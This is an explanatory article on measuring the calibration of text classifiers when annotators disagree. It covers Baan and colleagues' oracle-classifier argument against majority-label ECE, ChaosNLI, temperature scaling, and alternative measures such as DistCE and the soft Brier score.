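# Baan, Plank and colleagues on calibration and predictive probabilities when humans disagree

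## Calibration, gold labels and human disagreement

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most classifiers are neural networks, which produce a probability for every category along with their answer. These probabilities help in deciding when to pass a doubtful case to a person, provided they are reliable. Researchers check this by comparing the classifier's answers with people's answers, but on many language tasks people give different answers to the same question.

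*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example on which people split almost evenly. Given the sentence "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom", 100 people judged whether "The woman is sewing" was correct. Of these, 35 chose "definitely correct", 34 chose "definitely incorrect" and 31 chose "neither". A loom is for weaving, which is strictly a different craft from sewing, but some people may have treated the two as close enough, and others may have thought the woman could be sewing as well.

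Suppose a classifier puts 50% on "correct" for this pair. That number could be read as the chance that the classifier's answer is right, or as an estimate that half of all people would pick that answer. The estimate about people is too high, since only 35 in 100 picked it. Checking whether the answer has a 50% chance of being right would take many other predictions made at 50%, and some way of marking each one right or wrong.

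Joris Baan, Wilker Aziz, Barbara Plank and Raquel Fernández wrote two papers on the problem. In the 2022 paper, they ask whether it makes sense to test a classifier's probabilities against the majority's answer when people inherently disagree. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024), they ask which of the two meanings researchers intend when evaluating such a probability, and whether one set of probabilities can express both meanings. The work is part of Baan's doctoral project at the University of Amsterdam, *Interpretable uncertainty in NLP systems using human uncertainty*. The European research network ELLIS lists Fernández as the project's primary host and Plank, of Munich and Copenhagen, as its exchange host.

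### Natural language inference and its labels

The loom pair comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes "neutral" as meaning that the premise and hypothesis are unrelated, and by that description hardly anyone could call the loom pair neutral. The people who labeled the pair were given a looser option, "neither", and 31 of them chose it.

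A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible labels for one input, for instance 50% entailment, 20% neutral and 30% contradiction. The model's answer is normally the label with the highest probability, and researchers call that probability the model's confidence.

People's answers form a distribution too. The human judgment distribution is the share of people who would give each label to an input, and one estimates it by counting. If $n_c$ of $n$ annotators gave input $x$ the label $c$, the estimate is the relative frequency

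$$\bar{\pi}_c(x) = \frac{n_c}{n}$$

which for the loom pair comes to 0.35, 0.31 and 0.34. Baan and colleagues treat annotators as drawing their labels independently from one shared distribution, and they concede that this simplifies matters, since a crowd may contain groups that judge differently. The estimate also has sampling error. With 100 votes, a share of 35% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a second hundred people could easily put contradiction or neutral first.

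Most datasets discard the share of annotators who chose each label and keep only the majority label as the single correct, or "gold", answer. The standard NLI collections base this label on very few votes. SNLI, which *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced, has five labels for each pair in its validated portion, with one from the worker who wrote the hypothesis and four from others. A label needs three votes to become gold. All five annotators agreed on 58.3% of those pairs, and 2.0% got no gold label. MNLI, a later collection with more varied text, follows the same rule, and *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) advises excluding pairs without a gold label from standard evaluations.

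Five votes don't give a reliable gold label for a pair like the loom one. If five people are drawn at random from a population that splits 35/31/34 between entailment, neutral and contradiction, the gold label is entailment about 24% of the time, neutral 18% and contradiction 22%. In the remaining draws, a little over a third, no label gets three votes.

### Variation and error

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in annotation. Annotators doing their best may still choose different labels because the text is ambiguous, they are unsure, they really disagree, or more than one label is right. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter suggests that the views cannot all hold. Researchers have long tended to treat these differences as noise that better instructions or more careful workers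 would remove. Plank distinguishes them from annotation errors, such as a wrong label from an annotator whose attention slipped, which are not worth preserving. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) defines an error as a label assigned for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction or a fault in the interface.

The distinction between labeling errors and real disagreement is hard to apply in practice, because a label alone doesn't show why an annotator chose it. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng, Plank and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reasons by having four annotators label 500 MNLI pairs and explain each label in one sentence. A month or more later, each annotator judged all the explanations, which were anonymized and included their own. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.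 By that test, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one wrong label, which is a lot for trained annotators working carefully. But much of the variation remained, with an average of 1.76 different labels per pair before the check and 1.50 after it.

An example from Weber-Genzel and colleagues shows how blurred the line between error and valid disagreement can be. The premise puts the price of newspaper preprints "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives cents, not dollars, but later rejected this reasoning. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues followed the first annotator's later judgment and counted the label as an error, but they state that the field has no theory that would settle such cases.

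Mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole split on a pair like the loom one, since three nearly equal groups would mean that most of the crowd had erred. When 93 people choose one label and seven choose another, the seven could have made a mistake or could really disagree.

### Confidence calibration and its usual measure

Calibration is the property that predictions made with probability $p$ turn out correct in a fraction $p$ of cases. If a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, then 90 of them should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the version now in common use, confidence calibration, which looks only at the model's top label. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y^*$ for the gold label and $\hat{P}$ for the model's confidence, it requires

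$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y^* \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Nobody can test this directly on real data, because two predictions seldom have exactly the same confidence. The usual way round is to put predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over those bins, weighted by how many predictions each one holds:

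$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. For the predictions in a bin, acc is the fraction that match the gold label and conf is the average confidence. A perfect score is zero.

Say a model labels 100 sentence pairs and there are two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for anything above.

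| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 40 | 0.45 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.5 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. The model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, and these errors do not cancel because the formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap. Opposite errors within the same bin do cancel, so putting all 100 predictions into one bin gives an average confidence of 0.72, an accuracy of 0.67 and an ECE of only 0.05.

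This sensitivity to binning is a well-known criticism of ECE, and Pavlovic (2025) describes several others in *Understanding Model Calibration*. A model can have a low ECE without being good. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a model that always answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. ECE also leaves out the probabilities below the top label, so it does not distinguish a predictive distribution of 50/49/1 from one of 50/25/25. Pavlovic finds that ECE is still widely used despite these problems. The 2022 paper makes a different criticism, which is that the word "correct" in the definition presupposes a gold label that does not exist for some inputs.

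Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were badly overconfident, whereas a small network from the 1990s had been well calibrated. They also found that a very simple repair, temperature scaling, worked. A network computes a raw score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. For instance, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and a temperature of 2 changes these to about 51%, 31% and 19%. One normally fits the temperature on held-out data, choosing the value that makes the gold labels most probable. Scaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. In the 2017 experiments, temperature scaling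 reduced one image network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

All of that fitting and scoring uses one gold label per input. Comparing a model's probabilities with the spread of human answers requires many labels for the same input, which few datasets have.

### ChaosNLI

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing collections, or 464,500 labels in all. One of these collections, αNLI, uses a somewhat different task, in which the annotator reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the likelier of two explanations for what happened in between.

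| Source | Items | Selection | Options | Old label no longer the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 of about 10,000 | Only 3 of 5 earlier annotators agreed | 3 | 25% |
| MNLI | 1,599 of about 10,000 | Only 3 of 5 earlier annotators agreed | 3 | 32% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | Whole development set | 2 | 11% |

Baan and colleagues describe all three parts as having three classes and as selected for borderline agreement, but this is true only of the SNLI and MNLI parts. The error doesn't affect their results, because they ran their experiments on those two parts.

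Nie and colleagues wanted to record disagreement, so they could not use agreement between workers as a sign of quality. Instead, they tested workers on easy items that had a near-unanimous answer. Every worker had to get five of these right before starting, and about one in ten items after that was a hidden check. Anyone who fell below 75% on the checks lost access to the task. On the NLI parts, 40% of applicants failed the entry test. Those who stayed scored around 92% on the easy items, so the final counts may include some mistakes, but far too few to produce a split like 35/31/34.

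Another limitation is that the instructions required workers to choose the best category even when they felt uncertain. One SNLI pair, about a person gliding under a parachute, received 50 votes for entailment and 50 for neutral. This split could come from two groups of workers who were quite sure of their answers or from a hundred workers who were each undecided, and one vote per person isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

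The SNLI part of ChaosNLI covers only the contentious 15% or so of the set it came from. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels each for 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of the labels, a measure of spread that is zero when everyone agrees, was 0.31 for those pairs and 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. An average over ChaosNLI therefore overstates how much people disagree about ordinary SNLI pairs, probably by a wide margin.

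It also makes models look worse than they would on the full sets. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy fell from about 0.9 on the items with most human agreement to about 0.5 on those with least. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same pattern in much newer systems. It compared the votes of nine language models with the 100 human votes and measured how much of one distribution would have to move to match the other. The figure was 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. A model's overall result on ChaosNLI therefore depends heavily on the mix of items.

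The filter was also rough. With only five votes per pair, some that looked borderline turned out to be clear. A pair about a woman wearing headphones had three votes for entailment and two for neutral in SNLI, but 93 of the 100 new votes were for neutral. Researchers can even out the mix afterwards, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) does by sampling about equally from items with low, medium and high human entropy. The sample will still lack the thousands of SNLI and MNLI pairs that were left out of ChaosNLI because their five annotators mostly agreed. This selection affects the size of the effect in the 2022 paper. The paper's argument applies wherever people disagree, but it uses ChaosNLI to show this, where they disagree a great deal.

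## Why a perfect model of human judgments fails the standard calibration test

Baan and colleagues start from the requirement that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if its predictive distribution equals the human judgment distribution on every input. On the loom pair, such a classifier would give the crowd's exact vote shares. Its ECE is still above zero, and large on contentious data, so ECE must be comparing the predictions with something other than the crowd's votes.

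### The oracle classifier

The argument uses an imaginary model, the oracle classifier, whose probabilities for each input are the shares of human votes each label received. It can't classify new text because it needs the votes beforehand, but its ECE is easy to calculate on any dataset with several human labels per input.

The oracle's answer is the label with the largest vote share, which is the majority label and therefore the gold one, so the oracle is right every time and its accuracy is 1 in every bin. Its confidence is the share of people who chose the majority label, and that is below 1 wherever anybody disagreed. The gap in each bin is therefore 1 minus the average confidence, and adding up the bins gives

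$$\text{ECE}_{\text{oracle}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(1 - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_c \bar{\pi}_c(x_i)$$

or 1 minus the average majority share.

Suppose three items have majority shares of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The oracle gets all three right, but its confidence is below its accuracy by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so its ECE is 0.3. Putting the items into a single bin gives the same ECE, because the accuracy is still 1 and the average confidence is 0.7. The oracle is underconfident on every item, so this is different from the usual complaint about binning, which is that opposite errors cancel. To reach an ECE of zero with the same answers, the oracle would have to put 100% on every one of them, and its probabilities would then not show any of the disagreement.

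Baan and colleagues computed the oracle's ECE on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI and got 0.25, which means that the average majority share there is about 75%. They also trained RoBERTa on SNLI. This 2019 language model was a common choice for such experiments in 2022 but is far weaker than current systems. It matched the majority label on 74% of the items and had an ECE of 0.14. By this measure, RoBERTa was better calibrated than the oracle, even though the oracle reproduced every vote share exactly.

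The oracle's ECE of 0.25 depends only on the dataset's average majority share, so a stronger classifier would not change it. On a dataset where that share was 95%, the oracle's ECE would be only 0.05, and an ordinary model might well do worse.

The oracle also does worse than RoBERTa on classwise ECE, at 16% against 10%, so the problem is not limited to scores that use only the top label. Classwise ECE bins the items separately for each label. For neutral, say, it groups the items by the probability the model gave to neutral, then compares the average probability in each group with the fraction of items whose gold label is neutral. The final score averages the errors over the labels.

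For example, if people split 60/30/10 on an item, the oracle predicts that split but the gold label counts as 100/0/0. The oracle is therefore 40 points too low on the first label and 30 and 10 points too high on the others. These gaps add up to twice the top-label gap, so their average over three labels is two-thirds of the top-label gap. Two-thirds of a 25% top-label gap is about 17%, so the reported 16% is essentially the same error spread over three labels.

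### When the majority label is the right target

Someone who only wants to know whether the top answer will match the majority can reasonably call the oracle underconfident. On the item with a 60% majority, the oracle's answer is certain to match, yet its confidence is 0.6. A company that sent every answer with confidence below 0.65 to a human checker would have this one checked unnecessarily. ECE correctly shows underconfidence for that purpose. The 2022 conclusion therefore depends on requiring that a perfect model of human judgments pass the test, a requirement that someone with a different purpose need not accept.

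Vote shares really are underconfident when the votes are noisy guesses at a known answer. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) treated vote shares as probabilities and compared them with reference answers in 39 crowdsourced datasets. The average ECE was about 12%, and the shares were generally too low. The ECE was 16.9% on an older two-label entailment dataset of 800 pairs with ten votes each.

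If each annotator independently has a 70% chance of picking the right answer to a two-way question, the majority of a hundred votes is almost certainly right, but its share of the vote stays near 70%. Singer and colleagues prove that, under this kind of independence, the vote shares of a growing crowd become calibrated only if the annotators are, on average, almost always right. So the oracle's bad score is justified if disagreement is just noise around one correct answer.

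Which case applies depends on the task. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, suggest checking whether an objectively right answer exists and whether all mistakes do equal harm, however obvious the item. When both hold, as they may for a patient whose tumor a scan has missed, one should score the classifier against the true answers, which a biopsy can eventually supply. When no right answer exists, they define a classifier's usefulness as its expected agreement with a randomly chosen person. They recommend scoring it against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. (If there is a right answer but nobody can obtain it, and all mistakes do equal harm, they find no justified best practice.)

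Their argument against majority votes uses a classifier that always answers "positive" on items where 60% of people would say "positive". It agrees with a random person 60% of the time. Its expected accuracy is about 65% against the majority vote of three raters, 68% with five raters, and about 98% with 101, even though neither the classifier nor the population has changed. The oracle's accuracy of 1 on ChaosNLI is inflated in the same way, since it counts a 60% majority as though everyone had agreed.

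The requirement that Baan and colleagues set looks reasonable for natural language inference, since no further evidence could settle whether weaving on a loom counts as sewing. The choice of target hardly matters for pairs with a clear answer.

### Scoring against sampled labels

If the disagreement is legitimate, a simple repair lets researchers keep ECE. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, replace each majority label with a label drawn at random from the human judgment distribution. The definition of calibration then becomes

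$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = \tilde{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p, \qquad \tilde{Y} \sim \pi(X)$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the drawn label and $\pi(X)$ is the human judgment distribution for the input. They compute ECE in the usual way, repeat it for 100 sets of draws and average the results. Their name for this is true-label ECE, but a drawn label is no truer than a majority label, and sampled-label ECE is a clearer name.

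On the three items from before, the drawn label matches the oracle's answer with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.7, which equals the average confidence. The actual accuracy cannot be 0.7, since the oracle can only get none, one, two or all three items right. With all three in one bin, the expected ECE is about 0.20. Averaging over repeated draws does not remove this error, because ECE takes the absolute value of the gap in each draw. With 1,000 items of each kind in the bin, however, the accuracy stays so close to 0.7 that the expected error is below 0.01. Against majority labels, the error would remain 0.3 regardless of the number of items.

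*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) draws the same contrast for problems with two labels. In a simulation where the labels came from a fixed cutoff, a model with exactly the right probabilities had an ECE of 0.1151 at every sample size from 500 to 10,000. Leznik's measure avoids random draws by comparing the average confidence in a bin with the average probability label. The same substitution on the three items compares 0.7 with 0.7, so the error is exactly zero.

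The oracle therefore fails because calibration is measured against the majority label, not because predictions are grouped by confidence. Baan and colleagues' title, "Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree", is broader than the oracle argument supports. The argument supports only that researchers should stop measuring calibration against the majority label when humans disagree.

A model can still pass the repaired test without matching human judgments on each item. If it gave 0.7 to the top label of all three items, its expected accuracy would also equal its confidence. Its confidence would be too high on one item and too low on another, but these errors would cancel within the bin.

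### Fitting a temperature to majority labels

Majority labels also cause problems when researchers use them as gold labels for fitting a temperature. Suppose that on a group of items 70% of people choose one label and 30% choose another, and a model gives the more popular label a probability of 0.8. Every gold label is the popular one, so lowering the temperature always improves the fit by pushing the 0.8 closer to 1. If the gold labels are instead drawn at random from the human distribution, about 30% of them will be the less popular label. The best probability for the popular label is then 0.7, which requires a temperature of about 1.64.

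In real data, the model picks the wrong label on some items, which raises the temperature and keeps it above zero. Tao and colleagues prove that it is still lower than a temperature that fits the human distributions. They assume that on the ambiguous items the model picks the majority label and gives it a higher probability than the share of people who chose it. For one network on CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures with about 51 human labels each, the temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full distributions.

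They demonstrate the effect with a toy dataset of points in three clusters. The outer clusters have one certain label each, while points in the middle cluster have a 70% chance of one label and 30% of another. They trained a small network on majority labels, then fitted temperature scaling to the majority labels of held-out points. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident. Majority-label ECE, the usual measure, improved from 3.25% to 1.11%, but sampled-label ECE worsened from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard corrections gave nearly the same result, and in every case the remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster.

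On ChaosNLI, majority-label scaling reduced calibration error, but a good deal remained. Tao and colleagues took two models trained on MNLI, fitted the temperature on half of the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI items, and measured sampled-label ECE on the other half.

| Labels used to fit the temperature | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no scaling) | 27.79% | 35.97% |
| Majority labels | 10.55% | 11.63% |
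| One sampled annotation per item | 2.82% | 3.20% |
| Full human distributions | 3.22% | 3.45% |

One annotation per item is enough because the method fits a single number to about 1,500 items. Each annotation is a poor guide to its item, but the randomness averages out over the set. The repair therefore needs fewer annotations than a gold label based on five votes per item, but it works only if the annotators are chosen at random from the population of interest.

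Majority labels still did worse with Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible correction that adjusts each label's score using all the others. RoBERTa-Large's error was 11.55% when the correction was fitted to majority labels and 2.57% when it was fitted to the human distributions. Only the target differed, which is good evidence that the target explains the gap. Tao and colleagues accept that fitting to human distributions can worsen majority-label ECE, and someone who only cares about matching the majority should still use majority labels.

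In a smaller study, *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) also found a lower temperature with majority labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset, although the two temperatures came from different sets of items.

More recent results suggest that the harm from using majority labels varies by dataset. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments that five annotators had each rated for the severity of cyberbullying. Before any correction, the squared distance between predicted and actual vote shares was 0.294. Even a perfect model would score about 0.069, because five votes are a noisy sample. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the distance to 0.182, closing half the gap between the uncorrected score and a perfect model's. More flexible corrections reached 0.164 with majority labels and 0.144 with vote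 shares. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, the correction based on vote shares did no better than ordinary temperature scaling.

These results are more consistent with the ChaosNLI figures than they may seem. For RoBERTa-Large, scaling with majority labels removed about 17 of the 25 percentage points of error that scaling with sampled annotations removed. Much of the error in these models is overconfidence, which either kind of label can reveal. The number of votes may also matter, since a majority of five votes is less stable than a majority of a hundred, so it behaves a little more like a sampled label. On CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues found that majority-label scaling left more sampled-label error as they used more annotations per picture.

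## Comparing model and human distributions item by item

Sampled-label ECE, the fix by Tao and colleagues, is still an average, so errors on different items can cancel. Suppose half the items in a two-label dataset split people 90/10, the other half split them 50/50, and a model predicts 70/30 for all of them. About 70% of randomly drawn labels match the model's answer, so its sampled-label ECE tends to zero as the dataset grows. But the model is off by 20 percentage points on every item, and its probabilities don't distinguish the clear items from the disputed ones.

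Baan and colleagues rule this out by requiring a match on each input separately:

$$\Pr(Y = c \mid X = x) = f_c(x) \quad \text{for every label } c$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $c$, and the left side is the probability that a person would choose that label for input $x$. The vote shares $\bar{\pi}_c(x)$ estimate the left side. This condition needs no bins, and a researcher can look at the error of each prediction separately.

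### EntCE, RankCS and DistCE

Real models hardly ever match the vote shares exactly, so the 2022 paper proposes three measures of how far they miss. The human entropy calibration error (EntCE) compares how spread out the two distributions are, the human ranking calibration score (RankCS) compares the order of the labels, and the human distribution calibration error (DistCE) compares the probabilities themselves:

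$$\text{EntCE}(x) = H(\mathbf{f}(x)) - H(\bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(x)), \qquad H(\mathbf{p}) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

$$\text{RankCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[\text{order of } \mathbf{f}(x_n) = \text{order of } \bar{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(x_n)\bigr]$$

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \bigl|f_c(x) - \bar{\pi}_c(x)\bigr|$$

The square bracket in RankCS equals 1 if the model and the crowd put all the labels in the same order, and 0 otherwise.

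Suppose people split 60/30/10 between entailment, neutral and contradiction, and a model predicts 70/10/20. The entropy is 0.80 for the model and 0.90 for people, so EntCE is −0.10. The model ranks the top label correctly but swaps the other two, so this item adds nothing to RankCS. The three probabilities differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and DistCE is half the sum of these differences, or 0.2.

The formula makes EntCE positive when the model is more uncertain than people are and negative when it is less uncertain. A sentence in the paper's appendix wrongly describes positive values as overconfidence, but the results reported there follow the formula.

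EntCE can be zero for a very bad prediction. If the model had predicted 10/30/60 on the same item, its entropy would equal the crowd's even though it had swapped the most and least popular labels. Its DistCE would be 0.5. DistCE is the strictest of the three measures because it is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is also the largest error the model can make about any set of labels. With a DistCE of 0.2, the model's estimate of the share of people who would choose "entailment or contradiction", or any other combination, is wrong by at most 20 percentage points.

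RankCS is unstable when votes are nearly tied. A second group of annotators could easily rank the labels of the loom pair differently, and a model with almost perfect probabilities might then get no credit for that item. Baan and colleagues also leave open how to treat exact ties.

### What temperature scaling changes

Yuxia Wang and colleagues claimed in 2022 that ECE was a good substitute for measuring a model's distance from human judgments, and that temperature scaling was a suitable way to reduce that distance. Baan and colleagues tested this with their RoBERTa model on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They tuned the temperature on the test items, which isn't normal practice, to see the best that scaling could achieve. A temperature of 2.0 gave the lowest ECE.

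| Measure | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average size of EntCE, ignoring its sign | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 |

ECE fell by more than three-quarters, while average DistCE fell by only about 15%. RankCS stayed the same because scaling never changes the order of the labels.

Scaling produced a small gain because it left fewer very bad predictions, though this was partly offset by fewer nearly perfect ones. It flattens every prediction, including those on items where people agree and the model was rightly confident. The average signed EntCE rose from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain on average. It also began to put noticeable probability on the least likely label, which people seldom choose.

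This is good evidence that a low ECE does not imply a close match to human judgments. It is weaker evidence against temperature scaling, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that minimized ECE. A temperature that minimized DistCE might have done somewhat better.

Still, no single temperature can make a model more certain on one item and less certain on another. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained DeBERTa, a model of the same general type as RoBERTa, on ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others. When the model was trained on majority labels, the correlation between its entropy and the human entropy was 0.49, both before and after temperature scaling. Training on the human vote shares raised the correlation to 0.64.

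Kohli also tried label smoothing, which takes a fixed part of the probability from each majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. The comparison used KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions. On the third of items where people disagreed most, heavy smoothing did slightly better than training on vote shares, with a divergence of 0.143 against 0.167. On the third where they agreed most, its divergence was more than twice as high, at 0.265 against 0.121. Baan and colleagues saw the same trade-off with temperature scaling.

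### Classifiers made of 20 votes

An average DistCE of 0.22 is hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. Baan and colleagues made one by drawing 20 of the 100 votes for each pair and treating the share of each label among those 20 as a classifier's prediction. They did this twice, scored both human "classifiers" against all 100 votes, and compared the spread of their DistCE values with RoBERTa's.

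The KL divergence between the two human distributions was 0.004. From the first human distribution to RoBERTa's, it was 0.688, or 0.611 after temperature scaling. The paper describes these figures as 150 to 170 times larger than 0.004, but a ratio to a number so close to zero is not very informative. For a better sense of scale, a rough calculation shows that on an item that splits 75/20/5, the shares among 20 votes differ from the full distribution by a little under 0.1 on average, which is less than half of RoBERTa's average error even after temperature scaling.

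The 20 votes are among the 100 reference votes, so the human classifiers look somewhat better than 20 new people would. That advantage is far too small to explain the gap.

### Is DistCE a proper scoring rule?

Baan and colleagues say one advantage of DistCE is that it is a proper scoring rule, and they cite Gneiting and Raftery on the benefits of such rules. A scoring rule assigns a score to a probability forecast based on the outcome. In an earlier version of the cited paper, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), Gneiting and Raftery call a rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if they would expect a worse score from any other report.

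If the human distribution is known exactly, a model that predicts it gets a DistCE of zero, the best possible score. But researchers have only a sample of votes, and when the sample is small, an overconfident prediction can have a better expected score than the true distribution. Suppose 70% of people would choose label A for an item and 30% would choose label B, but only one person votes. A prediction of 70/30 has a DistCE of 0.3 if the vote is for A and 0.7 if it is for B, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A prediction of 100/0 scores 0 if the vote is for A and 1 if it is for B, so its expected score is 0.30, which is better because lower scores are better.

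The Brier score avoids this problem by adding up the squared differences instead of the absolute ones. Its expected value is 0.42 for the honest prediction and 0.60 for false certainty. When an item has several votes, the sum of squared differences between the prediction and the vote shares is often called the soft Brier score.

| Votes per item | DistCE, honest 70/30 | DistCE, certain 100/0 | Soft Brier, honest 70/30 | Soft Brier, certain 100/0 |
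|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.18 |

These figures follow from simple arithmetic, and the one-vote case is already known. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) show in *Properization* that the absolute difference between a forecast probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1 is an improper score, because the forecaster does best by reporting 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to their real belief. With two labels and one vote, DistCE equals this absolute difference. Gneiting and Raftery also quote a condition from Leonard Savage that excludes DistCE. If a proper rule leads to a symmetric distance between two-outcome forecasts, that distance must depend on the squared difference in probability, whereas DistCE depends on the absolute difference.

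This happens because DistCE measures absolute error, so with two labels its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the median of the distribution of observed vote shares. With five votes and a true share of 70%, that median is 80%, though predicting it instead of the true share lowers the expected error only slightly, from 0.173 to 0.167. When the true share is 90%, all five votes usually agree, and predicting 100% gives an expected error of 0.10, against 0.12 for predicting 90%. With 100 votes, the median is practically the true share, so the flaw hardly affects the results on ChaosNLI.

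It could matter more where researchers train models on a few votes per item. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness on texts with three to six annotators each. Part of the reward was 1 minus a distance that is identical to DistCE when there are two labels. They aimed partly to reduce overconfidence, but on texts where nine in ten people would agree, a model gets the highest average score on this part of the reward by being completely certain.

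The soft Brier score avoids the problem for any number of votes. If $\pi_c$ is the true share for label $c$ and $n$ people vote independently, its expected value is

$$\sum_c (f_c - \pi_c)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \pi_c(1-\pi_c)$$

The second part is the noise in the votes, which the model cannot affect, so honest probabilities always give the best expected score. DistCE nevertheless remains common as Manhattan distance, which is the same sum without the factor of one half. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a shared task on learning from disagreement that used it to score systems. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports both Manhattan distance and the soft Brier score, which seems sensible, since the distance is easier to interpret and the Brier score is safer for ranking models.

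### How many annotations are enough

The 2022 paper leaves open how many votes per item a good estimate requires, which depends on the purpose of the estimate. Tao and colleagues could fit a temperature with one vote per item because they needed only one number for the whole dataset.

Training a model to predict the distributions takes more votes per item. Kohli trained DeBERTa on vote shares from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 annotators per item and always tested it against all 100 votes. The percentages below show how much of the improvement over majority labels each number of votes achieved, counting the improvement from 100 votes as 100%.

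| Votes per training item | Closeness to human distributions (KL) | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which take more votes to estimate. Kohli found a similar pattern on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations.

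How well a small crowd reproduces the full crowd's entropy matters more for testing a model. In Kohli's data, the correlation between the small and full crowds' entropies was 0.44 with three votes, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with 20. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also arrives at about 20 annotators for the related task of measuring how polarized opinion on an item is, and finds little improvement beyond that.

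Fewer people may be enough if each gives more information. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had about six people judge each image of a handwritten or synthetic digit. Each person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for all ten digits instead of picking one. This lets an undecided annotator express doubt, which the single forced choice in ChaosNLI does not allow. Training on these answers improved calibration on difficult images compared with training on the majority label.

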